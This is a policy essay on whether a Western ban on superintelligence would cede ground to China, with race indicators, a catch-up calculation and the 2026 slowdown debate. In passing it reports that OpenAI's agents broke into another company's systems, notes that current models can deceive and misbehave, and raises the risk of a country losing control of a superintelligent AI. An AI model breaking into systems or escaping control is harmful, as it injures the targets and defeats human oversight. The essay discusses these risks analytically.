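Chinese commentators have already responded to a milder idea, Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow down. The Global Times cited experts who called it containment. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

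The Global Times chooses experts who agree with it, but the suspicion has some basis. Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation. He wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, as Chen Qingrui (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. In the same article, Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, makes the more careful objection that AI rules should not lock in the advantages some countries already have.

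A ban that applied only to Western laboratories would be harder to describe as containment, since it would hurt American companies the most. Beijing might still suspect a trap. Chinese officials cannot inspect American laboratories, and they know from Mythos that the best American models may never go on public sale. If OpenAI and Anthropic said they had stopped, Chinese officials might wonder whether the work had moved to a military laboratory.

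Beijing might also be relieved by an American halt. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expects Beijing to be content to let Americans who fear their own AI slow it down while China carries on. Rapley argues that Chinese leaders worry more about jobs, cybersecurity and political stability than about runaway machines, and that America is running a sprint and China a marathon. On that view, an American halt would remove a threat without giving China a reason to hurry.

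Chinese companies would be more likely to see an opportunity. DeepSeek's founder wants AGI regardless of what anyone else does, and Alibaba would welcome the customers of any American rival that fell behind. These companies would continue their present work unless Beijing stopped them, but that would not be a national race.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, has warned that a government which comes late to believing in AGI may act dangerously. Thinking itself far behind in a contest that mattered more than any other, it might rush a system into use without testing it, or try to sabotage its rival. A government that had thought about AGI for years would be less likely to panic.

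This warning could count both for and against a ban. If Western governments outlawed superintelligence, Chinese leaders who had dismissed it as a Silicon Valley fantasy might conclude that American intelligence agencies had reason to think it was possible, and start a programme of their own. But a sudden American breakthrough, which a ban is meant to prevent, would be much more likely than a law to convince them to take AGI seriously. In 2026 an American advance, Mythos, frightened Beijing, while American talk of slowing down mostly drew sarcasm.

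A ban therefore seems more likely to calm the Chinese state than to provoke it, but judging by the chip programme, this may depend on Washington not tightening chip controls at the same time. Beijing mobilised when Washington cut it off from something it needed. A ban combined with harsher chip controls might look to Beijing like a repeat of 2018 and 2022, and could revive the sense of emergency that the ban would otherwise reduce. Supporters of a ban who also want tighter controls should take this risk seriously, even if they decide to accept it.

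### Four signs of a race

The table turns ChinaTalk's test for a race, pooled resources and a changed public tone, into four signs that outsiders can look for.

| Sign | Where it stood in late 2026 | What would point to a race |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | A draft plan for linked data centres; the largest known site probably serves many customers | One laboratory gets most of a year's best chips |
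| A national AGI project | None announced; a state fund can vote at DeepSeek | A named leader, a budget and a deadline |
| Secrecy around laboratories | Rising quickly | Laboratories stop publishing and researchers vanish from public life |
| An end to open-weight releases | Under discussion, but releases continue | Officials reserve the best models for the state |

The state has used whole-nation language about AI to mobilise for AI Plus rather than for a race to AGI. In August, Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) described "nationwide capabilities" that would create momentum for broader commercial deployment.

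Secrecy has changed the most. Since early 2026, officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission as well, even for short trips. That month Beijing also introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industry or technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

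Alarm over a foreign takeover explains these rules more simply than preparation for a race does. Officials were alarmed when the American company Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion, and in April they ordered Meta to undo the deal. A government that saw AI only as a valuable industry would also try to keep its engineers at home. By contrast, Reuters reported that some engineers on the Shenzhen lithography project worked under false names. If well-known AI researchers began to disappear from conferences and author lists, that would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial protection.

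Of the policies that could signal a switch to a race, officials seem least decided on the one for open-weight models. In June and early July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones and some not yet released. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, also reports that officials considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. Officials had made no decision, and any limits might apply only to future models. In May, legal experts at a roundtable had proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. *US-China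 AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing was also weighing controls on training data and chip designs.

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 8 July 2026) quoted analysts who thought a change in the rules might be imminent. Nine days later Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must encourage open source, and Moonshot and Z.ai then released the weights of strong new models. Webster doubts that this settled the matter, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Beijing could stop the releases whenever it liked, so it must have judged the risks acceptable so far. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests might change that judgement, but that fear of dissidents with powerful models is unlikely to, since the state already watches its internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware.

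An end to open releases would not by itself be good evidence of a race, because it could have other causes, such as fear of hackers, a wish to charge higher prices or retaliation against American export controls. Pooled compute would be much better evidence, because officials would have to take the chips away from the users AI Plus is supposed to serve.

### What outsiders could miss

Large construction projects are the easiest sign for outside observers to detect. Huawei's campus at Horinger, which is visible in satellite images, took about 20 months from the start of land clearing to the opening of its first building. Foreign governments would probably have a year or more of warning if China built a new site large enough to match the biggest American ones.

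Outside observers would get much less warning if Beijing used existing data centres, because satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are answering questions from hospitals or training one enormous model. The likeliest clues would be customer complaints about shortages, rising rental prices and delayed products, and these might take months to interpret. If Beijing trained the model on chips rented abroad, the training run would be visible mainly to the companies that own the data centres.

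Secrecy would also make a switch harder to detect. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese laboratories comes from technical reports, open models, conference talks and the occasional leaked transcript. Travel bans and limits on releases would reduce all of these, whatever their purpose, so observers could learn less about the laboratories just as their doubts were growing. The Shenzhen team reportedly finished its lithography prototype in early 2025, but the public learned of it only in December.

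A small effort would be the hardest to detect. If Liang is right that continual learning needs ideas more than chips, a few dozen researchers working on it with several thousand chips would look from the outside like any other Chinese AI company.

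## How much ground a Western ban would cede

How much ground a ban would cede depends on what it forbids and on what China does next, and American politicians tend to conflate different restrictions. On 13 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he criticized a moratorium on developing AI. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a narrower restriction than either.

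### Three kinds of restriction

A *freeze* would bar American companies from training models stronger than their best existing ones. A *high-threshold ban* would let them keep improving their models until they came close to superintelligence. *Deployment limits* would restrict what people may do with AI, for example by keeping agents out of hospitals, regardless of how capable the model is.

If China cares mainly about diffusion, it would gain most from Western limits on deployment, because that is where it is competing. If American hospitals could not use AI agents, for example, Chinese suppliers would face less competition, learn from more customers and sell the resulting products abroad. A freeze would help China less. Its developers could close the remaining gap in quality, but American companies would keep their present models and customers. A high-threshold ban would help it least,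 because American companies could keep improving their products up to the threshold and China would not be trying to build anything beyond it.

Johnson's warning about regulation in general is strongest against limits on deployment, which supporters of a ban, including the Statement's organisers, rarely ask for.

But a high-threshold ban cedes little ground only while the threshold is far away, and most of its supporters want it because they fear the threshold is near. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If superintelligence is a year away, American companies would have at most a year of unrestricted development left under the ban. Regulators would also want to stop them before the threshold, because no test can measure exactly how close a model is to it. On those assumptions, the ban would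 soon become a freeze.

### How long China would need to catch up

A simple calculation gives a sense of how fast a freeze would cost America its lead. The numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose China's best models match the best American ones of *g* months ago. As long as that gap stays the same, China makes one month of progress every month. Suppose also that a share *d* of this progress depends on American progress, because Chinese laboratories distil each new American model or reproduce the methods that worked for it. If American development stops, China continues at 1 − *d* of its old speed and catches up after *g* / (1 − *d*) months.

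The table uses a gap of six months. Its last column measures China's lead in months of progress at the pace before the freeze.

| Share of China's progress that depends on the leader | China draws level after | Three years after the freeze, China leads by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 30 months | About 1 month |

Nobody has measured *d*, and people who disagree about distillation are in effect disagreeing about its value. Some opponents of a ban also say that China advances mainly by copying, which weakens their case. If they are right about copying, *d* is high, and China would need years to draw level and would then pull ahead slowly. In July Anthropic urged tighter export controls because, it said, Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending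 lead*). Copying can bring Chinese labs close to Western ones quickly, but it cannot take them past Western labs that have stopped.

Supporters of a ban also face a difficulty, because unless *d* equals 1, China will eventually pass the West if only the West stops. Even with *d* at 0.8, China would be 18 months ahead after ten years. A one-sided ban can buy time, but it can't keep the West ahead for decades by itself.

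A high-threshold ban delays the whole process. If the threshold is two years ahead of today's frontier and *d* is 0.5, America keeps its six-month lead for two years, and China reaches the threshold a year after that.

### What the calculation leaves out

The speed of China's independent progress depends on its supply of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. These figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. By the same rule, export controls that halved Chinese laboratories' chips would slow their own research by about 30 percent, lengthening the 12 months in the table to 17. Relaxing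 the controls enough to double their chips would shorten the time to between 8 and 9 months.

AI-driven research could either slow or speed China's efforts to catch up. If AI has recently doubled the speed of American progress but not of Chinese progress, the last six months of American work would take China a year to repeat, even if China did not depend on the leader. But Chinese models would do more of the research as they improved, so China could close the last part of the gap faster than the first. After catching up, Chinese laboratories could use frontier models to build better ones while American laboratories were legally barred from doing the same. This is the most serious omission, because a small Chinese lead might then grow at an increasing rate rather than a steady one.

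Theft could close the gap in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal models, copy algorithmic secrets or distil what it wants. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study for the claim that the leading laboratories are not on course to withstand a state's spies. A freeze would limit the damage, since thieves could take the last American models but would find no new ones a few months later. It would also give companies time to improve their security. However, unreleased American models may make the gap larger than six months.

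The calculation also assumes Chinese effort stays constant. It would rise if Beijing decided to race, and the signs of that would be hard to interpret. It could also fall. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown in September, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks this reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position. He expects China's view may change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

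Finally, governments can lift a ban. If an American laboratory could do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, it would make up a 12-month deficit in about 13 months. Catching up would probably take longer, because Parrack's ratio assumes equally capable AI on both sides and the American laboratory would start with the weaker system. The laboratory would also need to have kept its chips and research staff. Supporters of a ban who want American laboratories to be able to catch up after it is lifted therefore have a reason to let companies keep buying chips to serve customers.

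### What each kind of China would gain

If China is prioritizing the spread of applied AI, a ban would mainly lose the West markets. Chinese companies would supply models as good as their customers wanted and spend little on going further. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is thinning the profit margins on premium AI with cheaper models that are good enough for most uses, rather than fighting American control of the frontier. A freeze would speed this up, because customers pay a premium for models that are ahead, and after a year or two without a better American model, few would have a reason to pay it.

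If China is focused on spreading applied AI, it would gain almost nothing from a Western ban with a high threshold. American companies would still have far more chips to serve users, and American cloud providers could earn money by hosting Chinese open-weight models. Armies on both sides could keep putting existing AI into drones and logistics, since a ban on superintelligence would not cover those uses.

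If the Chinese laboratories are fast followers, a freeze would still end America's lead, but more slowly. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves this way. In their view, American companies are dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), and Chinese companies can piggyback on the results. Under a freeze, they would reach today's frontier in perhaps one to two and a half years. After that, without American work to follow, they would have to fund untested ideas and their own safety research. DeepSeek's founder would probably try, but companies that answer to impatient shareholders might not.

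The military loss in this case would mostly be in cyber operations. A lead gives Western defenders time to repair software flaws found by models such as Mythos before others can exploit them. That head start is already only months long, and it would end when Chinese models caught up.

If China is racing toward AGI, with the state pooling chips and laboratories needing little help from abroad, the opponents of a one-sided freeze are right. China would catch up in about six months and could then build superintelligence with no competitor. Its chip shortage would slow it down, but if it were sure of getting there first, it could spend several years collecting more.

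The ban would also fail to give the West the safety it wanted. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, says of the American industry that if even one major developer defects from a slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". The same holds between countries, because if superintelligence is dangerous to everyone, it hardly matters to the rest of the world which country's laboratory loses control of it.

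| Restriction on the West | If China is a diffuser | If China is a fast follower | If China is a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment limits | Large markets at home and abroad | Markets, and revenue that pays for research | The same, and indirectly some of the lead |
| Freeze at today's frontier | The price premium of the best models | The whole lead, within one to two and a half years | The lead within months, then a growing deficit |
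| High-threshold ban | Almost nothing | Nothing before the line, then parity at the line | Nothing before the line, then superintelligence |

The bottom row contains both the smallest and the largest losses, and almost all the difference comes from what a Chinese laboratory would do once it reached the line.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

A Western ban would cede the most ground if a country that kept racing gained a decisive strategic advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asserts that it would. As Matt Sheehan summarised Bessent's view to Thompson, a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave America permanently subservient. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, but doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would bring that kind of domination.

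Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, made a more moderate claim than "it's all over". In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that American military, intelligence, economic and scientific leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier". He described the frontier as only one of three dimensions of competition.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why the argument omits manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics, since China and America would still differ in all of these.

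A lead in AI would become decisive only if several things happened. The leader's AI would have to improve itself quickly enough to widen the lead. It would have to produce weapons or cyberattacks that disabled the rival's nuclear forces, including submarines at sea, nearly all at once. Factories would have to build whatever it designed before the rival noticed and reacted. And the leader would have to control the AI throughout. Each step could fail, and the physical ones would take time however capable the software was. Someone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion can still find all of this plausible, and nobody can test it in advance.

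Bauschard's last question, the most awkward for Bessent's position, is why we should assume that a country would still control the AI it built if that AI could overwhelm every other kind of power. This applies to China as much as to America. If China built superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it, China would be more likely to cause a disaster for everyone, itself included, than to win. If so, neither racing nor a ban that left China out would protect America.

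A lead in AI would be valuable even if it didn't let a country dominate the others. A country with better AI would probably be better at espionage, cyber operations and weapons design, and its rivals might give way more often in a crisis. America could lose these advantages if it alone froze AI development.

### The 2026 debate over slowing down

The call to slow down came from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. The company had already said that its models could increasingly design their own successors and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. On 12 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must slow down.

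Dario Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks spending an extra year or two on safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds limits agreed among democratic countries, and finally tries to bring in authoritarian countries. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains that this last step is meant to keep Chinese companies from speeding up while American ones hold back. Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to the evaluators, and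 Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

Amodei also thinks that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, and the catch-up calculation shows when that would be true. If American progress toward a given level takes 12 months longer, the share of China's progress that depends on America (*d*) slows down too, so China gains only 12 × (1 − *d*) months. America would keep some of a six-month lead after an extra year if *d* is above 0.5, and after two extra years if *d* is above 0.75. These conditions are demanding, which helps to explain why he combined the slowdown with tighter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. If these measures halved China's chips, the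 extra year would shorten America's lead by about four months instead of six when *d* is 0.5.

But the controls make Chinese cooperation less likely. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. In its investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times concluded that the executives really wanted to maintain their dominance of the market, and pointed out that their companies were still speeding up work on computing power, new models and stock-market listings. This was accurate in September, but it does not show that the executives' fears were insincere.

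Johnson's case against any moratorium rests on national security. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him as saying that losing the edge to China would have serious implications for "every American family". This is a strong argument against a one-sided freeze if China is a follower or a racer. It is weaker against a high-threshold ban, which would not affect the edge while the threshold was still some way off. Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But each company fears that its competitors will keep going if it stops, which is the same reasoning Johnson applies to China. Amodei's plan asks for government help partly because antitrust law may forbid American companies to agree on a common pace.

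Johnson thought Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another" and rejected only a transnational regulator. His position is thus compatible with the most careful version of the four-step argument, in which America could slow down if China did.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want to use trade threats to bring China into a mutual slowdown. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) starts from the premise that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that America should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses to join. The premise is persuasive, and it is a reason not to combine a slowdown with a promise to preserve the American lead. But the threat is risky, because American pressure over chips has already driven Beijing to mobilise once, and a threat over AI could convince sceptical officials that AGI must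 be worth racing for. China could also retaliate, since it refines most of the world's rare earths.

A high-threshold agreement would meet Salib's premise better than a mutual freeze. A freeze would keep China's models behind America's for as long as it lasted. If both countries agreed to stop at a threshold neither had reached, China could still catch up, and neither country would be permanently second. Each would still have to check that the other had stopped, and Leicht and Singer note that the science of verifying such promises is at an early stage.

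Washington's think tanks took up the question within days. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presented its experts' assessments of the companies' commitments. Brookings' podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) featured Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan on whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats. Chan's earlier work is relevant to the question in the podcast's title. If China mostly competes in efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines, an American slowdown at the frontier would have little effect on those contests.

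Parrack makes the most detailed case that America could run frontier research below its maximum speed, while continuing to deploy AI, without losing its advantage over China. He argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. At equal capability, a leading American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's research with well under a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Haste can also cause delays, as when failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

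Even if America only matched China's research, it could still run far more AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and America has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, America has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack thinks this is enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

This argument works better for a slowdown than for a ban. A laboratory that has slowed down can speed up if China comes too close, and that threat is part of what makes slowing down safe, but a laboratory under a legal ban can't respond until the law changes. Having more AI systems also helps only while the two sides' systems are about equally capable. If Chinese laboratories built AI far beyond any human expert, nine times as many weaker systems might not be enough to stop it. Parrack considers other weak points, including the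 chances that China pools its chips when America cannot and that export controls fail.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing itself in *Against racing to AGI*. Besides the dangers of haste, they fear nuclear instability, because a state that expects its rival to gain total superiority may strike first. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, and think it would secure most of the benefits racing promises at much lower risk. Their argument supports a deal between the two countries more than a ban by one of them, since the payoffs they assign make holding back alone the worst outcome.

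In November, Amodei distinguished more sharply between slowing AI development and stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Better evidence about China would not change the last two. He now wants legislation that sets a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

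The first steps are small. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. With *d* at 0.5, China would have gained about three weeks even if the whole American industry had stopped for six. Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

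### Ability without aims, and aims without ability

Some opponents of a ban reply that a careful government plans for what its rival can do, not what it intends, because leaders change their minds. They argue that if China can build superintelligence, America must assume that it will.

If a Western ban froze frontier development, Chinese companies would reach today's frontier by continuing the work they already do for customers and investors, so whether Xi believes in AGI would make little difference to how soon they got there. Aims would matter more after that. Going past the last American model would require someone to pay for experiments that may fail, at a scale nobody has tried, using scarce chips that other users want. Today the best candidates in China to do so are a few companies, not the state.

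Planning around China's ability rather than its aims also supports a different policy from the one its advocates usually recommend. Aims can change in a week, but AI ability grows only as fast as chip factories and data centres can be built. America could therefore stop now and resume if China's stock of advanced chips passed some agreed level, without knowing what Xi intended. That would require an honest count of the chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a Congress that could lift a ban within months, which may be harder. This approach would fail if a small team found a way to superintelligence that needed few chips, because the count would not reveal it.

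If China is not racing toward AGI, a ban that applies only above a high capability threshold would cede little ground while that threshold is far off. A freeze or deployment limits would still lose American companies customers, even if China had no interest in AGI. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask the right question, which is what the gap would look like if America slowed down. A small gap while American labs keep advancing the frontier doesn't answer it, and neither does a lack of urgency from the Chinese government while America is ahead.

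That conclusion is also weaker because DeepSeek does not need a national race to continue, and Beijing's leadership may change several times during a ban. Some of the harm from a ban would have nothing to do with China. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, and if those cures require AI more advanced than a ban allows, patients in every country would be worse off whatever China did.
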